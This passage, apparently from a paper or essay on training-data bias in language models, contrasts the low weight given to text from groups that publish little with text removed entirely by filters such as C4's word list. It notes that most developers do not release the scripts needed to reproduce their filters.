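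Of the two biases, a developer can more easily repair the one that arises when a group publishes little. The group's text has a small weight, but if it is recognisable from its context, a flexible model can still learn to predict it given enough training, and sampling it more often can speed this up. Text that a filter discards has zero weight, and no later reweighting can recover it.

Filtering is also harder for outsiders to check, because the evidence is in the text the developer discarded. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list because C4's developers had published their code. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to reproduce their filters.
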